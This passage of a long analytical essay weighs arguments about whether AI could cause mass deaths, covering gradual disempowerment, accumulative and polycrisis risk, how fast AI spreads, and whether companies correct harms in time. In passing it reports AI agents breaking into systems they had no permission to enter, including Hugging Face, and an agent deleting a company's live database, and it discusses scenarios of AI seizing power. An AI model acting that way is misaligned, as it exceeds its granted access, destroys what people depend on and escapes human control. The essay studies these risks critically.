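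The same numbers also support Christiano's side, because each AI would gain almost 90 units if they all agreed not to expand. Another commenter pointed out that an AI clever enough to run a company could presumably work this out and propose a deal.

Christiano also doubted that companies would lose much by looking after people. He imagined an economy in which people reinvest 99 per cent of their income on average, and one person reinvests only 95 per cent and spends the rest. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is even smaller:

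10,000^((0.95 − 0.99) / 0.99) ≈ 0.69

The big spender still has 69 per cent of the original share, in an economy 10,000 times larger.

Critch accepted that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. But he worried that ruthless companies would gain an early lead, and that everyone else would copy them or invest in them to keep up. He suggested that such companies would find it easier to cooperate because they shared a simple goal. Christiano pointed out that an American company that gave its best ideas to Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition should drive it out of business. That seems right. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but this doesn't explain why their agreement would harm people.

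The researcher Carl Shulman added that a few powerful governments could force companies to slow down. He argued that governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than their own survival, and that an honest AI adviser would warn them in time. This is a good argument if the advisers are honest and the governments can still enforce their laws. In the Production Web scenario, the companies become well defended before governments decide to act.

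Christiano has the stronger case on the narrow question of shareholders. Critch gives a believable account of how boards might give up control, but he doesn't show that they would fail to take it back when their own lives were at stake. Still, Christiano's argument depends on AI that reliably does what its owners want. In 2026, AI agents broke into systems they had no permission to enter, so companies can't yet count on such AI.

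People who own no shares also have little reason to be reassured by Christiano's argument. The poorest half of humanity owns about 2 per cent of the world's wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*. If AI served its owners perfectly but nobody needed to hire anyone, billions of people would depend on taxes or charity. Christiano mentions taxes, which already move a good deal of money from people who save a lot to people who don't, but governments would have to keep collecting them on behalf of people they no longer needed.

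### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments might not support people in an automated economy. They think institutions serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People can steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work, which may matter more.

In the United States, wages and other pay for work make up about 60 per cent of the economy, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Companies need people to make and buy their products. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideas are limited because they depend on living believers, and a movement that destroys its own community usually disappears with it.

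If AI did the work, these limits would weaken, even if no AI system tried to seize power. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy. It could also put down protests with machines instead of police or soldiers, who might refuse orders. Any company or country that kept people in important roles might fall behind those that didn't.

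Kulveit and colleagues support taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but they warn that this leaves people dependent on the government for income while the government no longer depends on them for revenue. The companies could also use their profits to lobby for lower taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable. But citizens with little political power can still live long lives. Life expectancy is about 80 in Kuwait and Qatar, which spend a lot of their oil money on their citizens. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small elite has kept much of the oil money, it is in the low sixties. All of these governments still need people, including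 soldiers and foreign oil workers.

Being needed doesn't always protect people either. The Chinese government depended on farmers' labour in 1959, yet it took their grain while they starved. It eventually changed course, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that a system that relies on people can't neglect their basic needs for ever, but millions had died by then. So a government's need for workers is one of several reasons for it to keep them alive, and probably not a very dependable one.

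### Richer, but with less land

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but lose control over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs although the economy looks prosperous. Only the second outcome necessarily threatens lives.

In a hypothetical example, people own 99 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. Automated companies that no longer answer to anyone own the other 1 per cent, which grows by 10 per cent a year, so their share of the total rises every year.

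| Years | People's wealth compared with the start | People's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 4.4 times | 79% |
| 70 | 7.9 times | 50% |
| 100 | 19 times | 12% |

After a century, people can afford far more manufactured goods, but the amount of land is fixed. If people and companies each spent the same fraction of their wealth on land, people would get only 12 per cent of the land. That couldn't feed today's population at today's yields, though better technology might raise yields.

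However, people would give up almost anything else before food. If they spent half of their wealth on land and the companies spent 5 per cent of theirs, people would still get 58 per cent of the land. Most people could therefore lose their influence over the economy long before they went hungry, though those who owned nothing could be in danger from the start.

Something similar happened in Bengal in 1943, when a famine killed between two and three million people. The economist Amartya Sen (1981) estimated that food supplies were only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. Wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, and rice prices rose far faster than farm labourers' wages. On Sen's account, the labourers starved because other people could outbid them. Historians still argue about how bad the harvest was, but the case makes absolute disempowerment much easier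 to believe, because it shows that people in a market economy can starve while there is food for sale.

Farmers already face a little of this competition. In the United States, solar power developers often pay landowners around $1,000 per acre each year, while farmers pay an average of about $160 to rent an acre of cropland. Solar farms still cover very little farmland because people need a limited amount of electricity, but automated companies might use much more.

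Running out of oxygen is much less likely. Burning all the world's known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use up only a few per cent of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The resulting damage to the climate would be terrible, and it would threaten harvests long before people had trouble breathing.

### When harms combine

The Production Web and gradual disempowerment each describe a single long process. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) instead describes accumulative risk, in which separate harms build up until a further shock brings a society down. The paper contrasts this with decisive risk, such as a superintelligent AI killing everyone because they are in the way of its goal.

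The difference affects which problems count as serious. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru were less "existentially serious" than his own fears. If risk is accumulative, problems such as disinformation, surveillance and job loss could contribute to a collapse, even though none of them could cause one alone.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake documents and recordings are so common that people can't agree on basic facts. Hackers use networks of household devices, such as refrigerators, to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier germs. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The germs or the attacks on the grid could kill people, and many more could die if the weakened society then collapsed. She doesn't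 estimate how many would die.

The argument depends on how quickly a society repairs the damage. Suppose it can survive any shock up to size 100. Each year, harms from AI lower that limit by 12 and repairs raise it by 10. After t years the limit is

100 − 2t

A shock of size 50 would be survivable for the first 25 years but not after that. If repairs raised the limit by 12 a year, the limit would stay at 100 no matter how long the harms continued.

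There is good evidence that the same kind of shock kills far more people in a weaker society. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed an estimated 100,000 to 316,000 people in Haiti. The following month, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, which released about 500 times as much energy, killed around 500 people in Chile. The comparison isn't exact because the Haitian earthquake was closer to a big city, but Chile also enforced strict building rules and had a government that could respond. It is much less clear that AI would weaken a country like Chile until it was as vulnerable as Haiti.

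*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes in more detail how the weakening might happen. A polycrisis is a group of crises that do more harm together than they would separately. For example, suppose an epidemic alone would kill 10,000 people and a cyberattack on hospitals alone would kill 100. If the attack comes during the epidemic and doubles the death rate among patients, the epidemic kills 20,000 people, almost twice the 10,100 that the two would have killed separately.

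Bales expects some harms from AI to make societies worse at dealing with other harms. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Governments could exhaust themselves responding to one emergency after another, much as covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people might not bother to fix problems that their money protected them from, and disinformation could keep everyone else from agreeing on what the problems are.

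This model doesn't depend on an AI that wants to take over the world, or on changes too fast for people to follow. Bales deliberately sets aside the ways AI might help, such as better cyber defence, and claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. He supports this modest claim reasonably well.

### Losing control without losing lives

Bales, like Kasirzadeh, is writing about existential catastrophe, which includes human extinction but also any permanent loss of humanity's chance of a good future. Such a catastrophe may not involve mass death. He describes three ways a polycrisis could lead to one.

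A few people, companies or countries could gain nearly all the power and keep it. Or people could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody was really in charge. Billions of people might live under either arrangement for centuries, most of them badly. AI systems could also seize power from a society too weak to resist, and might then kill everyone.

Bales's most direct routes from a polycrisis to mass death are in a footnote. A weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war, and AI might help people invent weapons deadlier than nuclear ones. The pandemic or war would cause most of the deaths, but the polycrisis would make that disaster worse or harder to prevent.

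Pollution could kill people more gradually. Bales worries that AI systems might pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing, and gives a highly polluting industrial policy as an example. People already run economies somewhat like this, and the World Health Organization estimates that outdoor air pollution caused 4.2 million early deaths in 2019. If an automated economy doubled that figure, millions more people would die each year, though humanity would be far from extinction. This seems more plausible than the end of the Production Web scenario, because it requires only that governments regulate automated factories badly.

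Critch is much more pessimistic. In 2021 he thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that competing societies would gradually lose control of their technology and die out this century. By 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he thought it 80 per cent likely that companies would develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, before the end of 2029. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a further 50 per cent chance that humanity would then gradually cede control of the Earth and die out from pollution, lack of resources or war, with the last people most likely dying between 2040 and 2050.

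That is a very short time for a gradual process. Kulveit and colleagues say only that gradual disempowerment "could plausibly" lead to extinction, and spend far more of their paper on the loss of human influence. One reader of Critch's post objected that AI advanced enough to run an economy without people would probably also make it possible to kill everyone quickly, so humanity might not last long enough to be slowly starved of resources.

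Critch chose to work on AI for health care partly because of this fear. Hospitals and drug companies need living patients, and he hopes their commercial interest in keeping people alive will influence what governments do.

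## Does AI spread slowly enough for society to adapt?

Critch fears that an automated economy could kill everyone by 2050, which would require companies to hand almost all their work to AI within about 25 years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations will need decades just to reorganise their work around AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the world a great deal, but slowly.

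If AI does spread slowly, most of the pathways to large-scale loss of life should fail, because their last premise is that correction comes too late. Doctors, companies and governments have many chances to notice a harm that takes decades to build up.

### Speed limits

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Inventing an AI method, building products with it and reorganising work around those products are separate stages.
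2. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention doesn't remove the limits on the later stages.
3. The limits are strictest where mistakes kill people, because users and regulators want evidence of safety first.
4. AI does harm mainly when people use it, so the slow stages give society time to adapt.

A company could make its language model ten times better over a weekend, but a hospital might still need two years to choose a supplier, connect the software to its patient records and train its nurses.

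Self-driving cars show how safety concerns slow product development. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could play against itself and losing harmed no one. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because letting an unskilled system practice on thousands of roads would have endangered people.

Even a good driver takes a long time to prove itself. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance is

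−ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12½ years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's medical example is the sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases at a Michigan hospital. It had done well in its maker's tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behavior, such as whether someone will commit another crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods.

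The sepsis model shows why hospitals should be cautious, but it is an odd example of slow diffusion, because hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when outside researchers published their test.

Electricity is the main historical example of slow adoption. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electricity had little effect on measured productivity for nearly 40 years. Factory owners at first replaced large steam engines with large electric motors, and gained little. The gains came once they realised they could send power wherever they needed it and arrange the whole factory around a production line, which also meant training and hiring workers differently.

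But electricity started killing people long before it made factories more productive. In 1889 a lineman died in front of a crowd in Manhattan after touching an overhead wire, and he was not the first. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit of electricity, but it could kill people without any such redesign. David's 40 years are therefore good evidence about how long an economy takes to change, but weak evidence about how long people have before a technology harms them.

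Narayanan and Kapoor's figures for AI come from an August 2024 survey of US adults. It found that 40 per cent used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all work hours. If workers got 25 per cent more done in each of those hours, labour productivity would rise by about 0.1 to 0.9 per cent.

### Fast adoption and the military

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. As of 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, even where no rule prevented it.

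They also exclude military AI, because much of it is secret and armed forces face different pressures. That is reasonable for an essay, but it leaves out one of the most likely counterexamples. The US military took up chatbots within months. If CNN's account of the Chinese ship is accurate, one analyst's use of a chatbot nearly led to an armed boarding. Mistakes in an intelligence report about nuclear components surely have serious consequences.

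### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. For instance, xAI's update to Grok reached the public with little caution from anyone.

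People can fit a language model into their work without asking anyone's permission, because it is general enough and similar enough to a human assistant. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and install software before it can use a sepsis model, while a doctor who wants a second opinion can open a chatbot. One of the writers, a doctor near San Francisco, types in treatment plans and asks whether he has missed anything, and he says a growing number of his colleagues do the same.

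The group also argues that the hours people spend using AI don't measure the consequences of that use. It suggests that a White House official could have got the tariff rates of April 2025 from a chatbot in one sitting. When asked, four popular AI models proposed a formula similar to the one behind the rates. But the government denies using AI, and the formula was simple enough for a person to invent, so the example mainly shows what could happen.

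An AI product could account for very little time in a survey of work hours and still cause thousands of deaths a year, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If a million doctors each ask a chatbot one two-minute question a week, this takes less than 0.1 per cent of a 40-hour week but adds up to 52 million questions a year. If one answer in 10,000 led to a death that would not otherwise have happened, 5,200 people would die each year.

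On self-driving cars, the group notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. It concludes that AI has been slow because it needs far more examples than a person does, which could change. That explains the slow learning well, but faster learning wouldn't reduce the 275 million miles of driving needed to test a car's safety. A car that learned to drive in an afternoon would still need a long record before anyone could be sure that it rarely killed people, and a company might not wait for that record before releasing it.

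### What the surveys measured

The AI Futures Project supports its reply with four surveys, and they are less impressive up close.

It says that 76 per cent of doctors use ChatGPT in clinical decisions. This figure seems to come from a 2024 poll of only about 100 doctors by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, an online network for doctors whose members may be keener on new software than their colleagues. In larger surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors using some form of AI rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 66 per cent in 2024, but that includes software that transcribes dictated notes. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, pointed out in September 2025 that the share using AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11 to 12 per cent.

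The gap between 76 and 12 per cent is partly due to different definitions. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction might report in one survey that she has used a chatbot in a clinical decision, but not report in another that she has used a diagnostic tool. So we don't know how often chatbots influence treatment, which is worrying in itself.

The AI Futures Project cites a rise in the share of lawyers using AI from 19 to 79 per cent in one year. Those figures come from Clio, which sells software to law firms. The American Bar Association found a rise from 11 to 30 per cent over the same period. Use grew quickly on either measure, but it is unclear whether most lawyers had tried AI by 2024.

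The 62 per cent figure for programmers is from a large survey by the website Stack Overflow, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that programmers have adopted AI very fast. The last survey found that 51 per cent of government employees use AI daily or several times a week. By the group's own reasoning, how often officials use AI is the wrong measure, because an official who uses it every day to tidy up emails is much less dangerous than one who uses it once to identify a ship's cargo.

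### Access and use

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but most of them may ignore it. Their best example is "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI as Normal Technology reported that almost a year after these models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on a given day.

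In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch automatically to longer reasoning. Within days, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the share of people using reasoning models each day rose from under 1 to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. When a company releases a capability this way, tens of millions of people can start relying on it without changing a habit or making a decision, even if it is faulty.

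The newsletter suggests that AI seems to spread so fast because new tools become available everywhere at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. People who got the internet in the 1990s had to wait until they could afford a computer, and by then they had often practised at work or at a friend's house. Narayanan and Kapoor think the loss of this wait has made diffusion only slightly faster, because most people decide not to use the tools. But the wait matters more for safety than they allow, because it also gave early users time to discover what went wrong.

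### Adoption by 2026

ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 500 million in April 2025 to about 900 million in February 2026, according to OpenAI. In *Technology and Social Change*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) says this may be the fastest adoption of a major technology in history, but that its economic impact remains unclear. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) says the way people are adopting it is so normal that it is boring.

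Businesses are well behind in adopting AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey of firms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. The share was expected to reach 22 per cent within six months, and by July 2026 it was at about that level.

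If the share keeps growing by half a percentage point a month, half of US firms will use AI by early 2031. But new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows at a steady rate. That ratio rose about 28 per cent in eight months, from 18/82 to 22/78. At that rate, half of firms would use AI after five more eight-month periods, in late 2029, and either date is much sooner than "decades".

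But a firm counts as a user even if it only uses a chatbot to write slogans. Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer functions, so only about 8 per cent of all firms (43 per cent of 18 per cent) used it in more than three. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI did so to help people with their tasks, and just 2 per cent reported cutting jobs because of it.

Bonney and colleagues also found that employment tended to fall at firms that built AI into their functions and invested in their operations. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no such association once the researchers accounted for this integration and investment. The finding is only a correlation, and some firms may have automated because they were already shrinking. But it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the economic effects come from reorganising work, and it suggests that jobs may be less safe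 once firms do reorganise.

The share of work hours spent using generative AI has risen too. Bick, Blandin and Deming, who ran the 2024 survey, later estimated it at 5.7 per cent for August 2025. That is well above the top of their earlier range, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the method had changed a little.

### Why people adopt faster than firms

A person can start using ChatGPT for free in about a minute, but a firm has to decide which records the software may access, who will check its output and who is liable for its mistakes. The firm may then have to change several people's jobs to benefit much from the software.

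The two figures also measure different things. A count of firms gives a café the same weight as a bank, and most firms are small. If one company with 900 workers uses AI and nine companies with ten workers each do not, then 10 per cent of firms use AI but 91 per cent of workers work at one that does. Weighting the Census figure by employment raises it from 18 to 32 per cent. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, the unweighted figure was 50 to 60 per cent.

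Some workers also use AI when their employer hasn't adopted it. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, more than the 18 per cent that used it in a business function. This supports the AI Futures Project's claim that AI often bypasses institutions. A regulator who asks a hospital's managers which AI products they have bought could easily miss the one its doctors use most.

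*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that a survey of adults leaves out AI that companies build into other software and probably misses the heaviest users. This objection has become stronger as agents have spread. An agent that pays suppliers all night adds nothing to the hours people spend using AI, so that measure could stay low while AI does a growing share of the work.

The critique also argues that smartphones and social media are a better comparison than the personal computer, and that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions, not about AI. The second point does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument here, because deaths from job loss or a failed power grid depend on what employers and grid operators do with AI, however remarkable it is.

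### The authors' updates in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly kept to their position. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) treats programming as the best test because AI is most capable there, adoption has been exceptionally fast, and few regulations restrict it. They find no mass layoffs they would attribute to AI capability.

In an interview published by Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan explains this by dividing a programmer's job into rough thirds. The first is deciding what to build, the second is writing and fixing the code, and the third is checking, delivering and maintaining it. AI has mainly sped up the second. If it made that third ten times faster and left the others alone, the whole job would take

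1/3 + 1/30 + 1/3 = 0.7

of the time it used to. The programmer would be about 1.4 times as productive, not ten times. Mounk asks what would stop AI from taking over the other two-thirds within a few years, perhaps in companies designed around it from the start. The arithmetic can't answer that, because it assumes that AI stays in the middle.

The evidence on other jobs is less consistent. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said that translators' employment had stayed more or less stable. Both could be true if many translators are self-employed and still count as employed when they have less work.

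In the same talk, given in July 2026, he splits diffusion into early adoption and a slower stage of adaptation, in which whole industries restructure. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has barely begun, even in software. One reason is reliability. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability, which includes giving consistent results and failing in ways people can undo, had improved by only five or ten percentage points. He says no agent can yet be general-purpose, automated and suitable for high-stakes work all at once.

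That advice is sound, but careless buyers can still try all three, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's live database was a general-purpose one. Unreliability slows the spread of AI only if people discover it before they depend on the AI.

Narayanan also thinks the framework holds only if there is no discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected such a discontinuity within two to ten years and called this the biggest disagreement between the two sides. Narayanan doubts that even self-improving AI would change everything at once. New medicines, for example, would still need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials.

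### Which harms have to wait for diffusion?

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their argument that AI spreads slowly is about jobs. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so their case on misuse rests instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

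| Pathway | What has to happen first | Protection from slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Automated economy | Most industries reorganise so that they can run without people | Strong |
| Job loss | Employers reorganise work around AI | Strong, but weaker in single occupations |
| Failing services | Operators let AI act unsupervised, or depend on the same AI supplier | Moderate |
| Harmful advice | Somebody asks a question and acts on the answer | Weak |
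| Deliberate attacks | One capable group gets a model | None |

An automated economy requires AI to spread further than any other scenario does, so it gives the most warning. If each industry took decades to adapt, the Production Web scenario would be unlikely to happen within a few years. But the extra time helps only if people use it to respond, and they may not, because in that scenario they enjoy almost every step.

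Job loss could also be sudden for some workers even if it is slow across the country. The Pennsylvania steelworkers lived through a local collapse while most of the American economy survived. If AI replaced call centre staff within three years but no other workers for twenty years, national statistics would look reassuring, but towns that depended on call centres could suffer much as the steel towns did.

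Essential services are in between. Their operators are usually cautious, and the FAA still has people approve its AI tool's suggestions. But a service can come to depend on AI through a supplier's update, without its operator choosing to adopt it. Hurried patches for flaws that AI discovered can also disrupt a hospital that has never bought an AI product.

AI advice can reach the public with almost no delay. Millions of people already ask ChatGPT about their health every day, and no organisation had to change how it works first. People are protected because most bad answers do little harm and many users check with someone else.

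With attacks, slow diffusion is a danger in its own right, because defenders are organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and they think restricting the best models would buy a few months at most. In the earlier illustration, a six-month head start, two months of which went on writing the patch, left 25 per cent of computers exposed. If the owners are small hospitals and water companies, and half of them need six months instead of two to install the patch, the figure is

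(1/2)^((6 − 2)/6) ≈ 63 per cent

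## Would smaller disasters lead to correction in time?

Slow diffusion offers little protection against bad advice or deliberate attacks, but early failures might limit the damage. A modest product might cause harm on a small scale, leading customers to complain, families to sue, and regulators to investigate. The company would then fix the fault before releasing anything more powerful. If AI harms usually follow this pattern, the fourth premise, that correction comes too late, will usually be false.

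Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its makers would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with an important decision.

### OpenAI's case for learning from use

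OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, studies how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that nobody can predict every problem from theory, so developers have to test their systems in the real world. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a commentary, quotes OpenAI's other main reason, which is that AI models have become more useful in small steps, so people have had time to adapt to each one.

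OpenAI has some evidence that releasing a model can reveal misuse that laboratory tests miss. It began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that people often misused them in ways other than those it had feared most. It had worried a lot about political disinformation, but it also caught people using the models to advertise dubious medical products, which a laboratory test for disinformation wouldn't have revealed.

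OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case. In limited internal use, a model that could work on a task for a long time failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring the model's whole course of action. It then restored limited access and concluded that the experience strengthened the case for iterative deployment. But because so few people had access, the case mainly supports small trials. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, a day after it detected that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

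Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had presented its cautious release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 as the product of an older view that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had worked on that release, replied that it was already iterative deployment. OpenAI had released larger and larger versions over nine months and published what it learned along the way. He also worried that the company now expected people to produce overwhelming evidence of danger before it would slow down.

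His complaint matters because "iterative deployment" can mean two very different policies. A company can widen access gradually, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or it can release an update to hundreds of millions of people within two days and fix it afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Companies learn from their failures under both policies, but only gradual access keeps those failures small.

### Robotaxis and social media

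Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether an industry corrects its mistakes depends on who bears the consequences. American meatpackers, steamboat owners and mine owners once competed by neglecting safety, because the harm fell on workers and passengers. They stopped competing this way once regulators made them pay for the harm.

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best modern example. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber suspended its tests and sold its self-driving business less than three years later. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, pulled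 ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety contributed to Waymo's success, though they compare only four companies.

Social media companies have faced much less pressure. Critics blame their recommendation algorithms for many social problems, but researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms do. Investigators can usually tell whether a car was at fault when it hits someone, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, but nobody can easily show that an app caused the depression of a teenager who spends hours a day on it.

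This contrast is useful, but correction in transport was harder than it suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people have had over a century to develop expectations about road safety, and that carmakers were not at first held responsible for it. Cars were killing more than 20,000 Americans a year by the mid-1920s, but Congress didn't require federal safety standards for new cars until 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying.

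Even in modern aviation, regulators can respond too late. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, American regulators let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. The regulators' analysis suggested that about 15 more could crash over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. Another crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model within days.

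Some AI failures will be easy to trace, like a car crash. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, investigators will probably be able to tell from the logs what it did. Harm from a chatbot that slightly raises its users' suicide rate would be harder to establish, as with social media, and the company might spend years disputing the evidence in good faith.

### An illustration: a harm that doubles

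In the example of one extra death per million users, the harm stayed constant during the response lag. If it grows, a delay does much more damage. Suppose an AI product is killing 100 people a year when somebody notices, and that an effective fix takes two years. If deaths double every d months, the yearly rate when the fix arrives is

100 × 2^(24/d)

The table also shows how many people die before the fix, and how many would die if the fix took only six months. All the numbers are invented.

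| Deaths double every | Yearly rate after two years | Deaths during the two years | Deaths if the fix takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 2 years | 200 | 290 | 55 |
| 1 year | 400 | 430 | 60 |
| 4 months | 6,400 | 3,000 | 90 |

The same warning and the same two-year delay can therefore lead to 290 deaths or 3,000. When deaths double every four months, about half of the 3,000 occur in the last four months, so even a slightly faster response would save many lives. Fixing the problem in six months instead of two years would prevent about 97 per cent of the 3,000 deaths.

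AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, but deaths needn't grow as fast as capabilities. If deaths grew in proportion to the number of users, ChatGPT's recent growth would suggest that they double about once a year. User growth can't continue at that rate for long, because three more doublings would take ChatGPT from 900 million users to 7.2 billion, most of the world's population. Deaths from attacks are the most likely to grow faster than the number of users, since one attacker can use a more capable model to harm many more people.

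### When the warning comes too late or teaches the wrong lesson

The table assumes that deaths begin as soon as people use the product, but some harms take much longer to appear. Britain imported most of its asbestos before 1980 and banned the last of it in 1999, but in the 2010s about 2,500 people a year were still dying of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

Job loss can also kill people after a delay, as the rise in opioid deaths five years after car plants closed suggests. Suppose an AI product causes deaths five years after it is used, and its use doubles every year. By the time it is killing 100 people a year, it has 32 times as many users as it had five years earlier. Even if the company withdraws it that day, the death rate will rise to 3,200 a year before it falls.

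If nobody knows what caused a small disaster, people may respond to the wrong thing. In June 1994 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. Police at first suspected a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was badly injured in it. Nine months later the cult released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people. An AI-assisted attack could be at least as confusing, because investigators might not know whether the attackers had used an AI model, or which one.

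The first disaster could also be a large one. Suppose that a disaster that kills at least 50 people has a probability of

(50/n)^a

of killing at least n. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who has studied the sizes of past conflicts with various colleagues, found patterns that correspond to an a of roughly 1.4 for terrorist attacks and 0.5 for wars.

| | Chance of at least 5,000 deaths | Chance of at least 1 million deaths |
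|---|---|---|
| a = 1.4, like terrorist attacks | 1 in 630 | 1 in 1 million |
| a = 0.5, like wars | 1 in 10 | 1 in 140 |

If AI disasters resembled past terrorist attacks, there would almost certainly be many small ones before a huge one. If they resembled wars, there would be a 10 per cent chance that the first disaster to cross California's threshold killed 5,000 people or more. Nobody knows which pattern is closer. An engineered pathogen is worrying because even the first one could spread beyond 50 people, while most failures of a single hospital or dispatch system would harm no more than that.

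Finally, learning what went wrong doesn't always let anyone fix it, since nobody can recall an open-weight model.

### The pauses of 2026

The incidents involving AI agents in 2026 are a fairly good test of whether the industry learns from small failures, because they were public and embarrassing and there are no reports that anyone was hurt.

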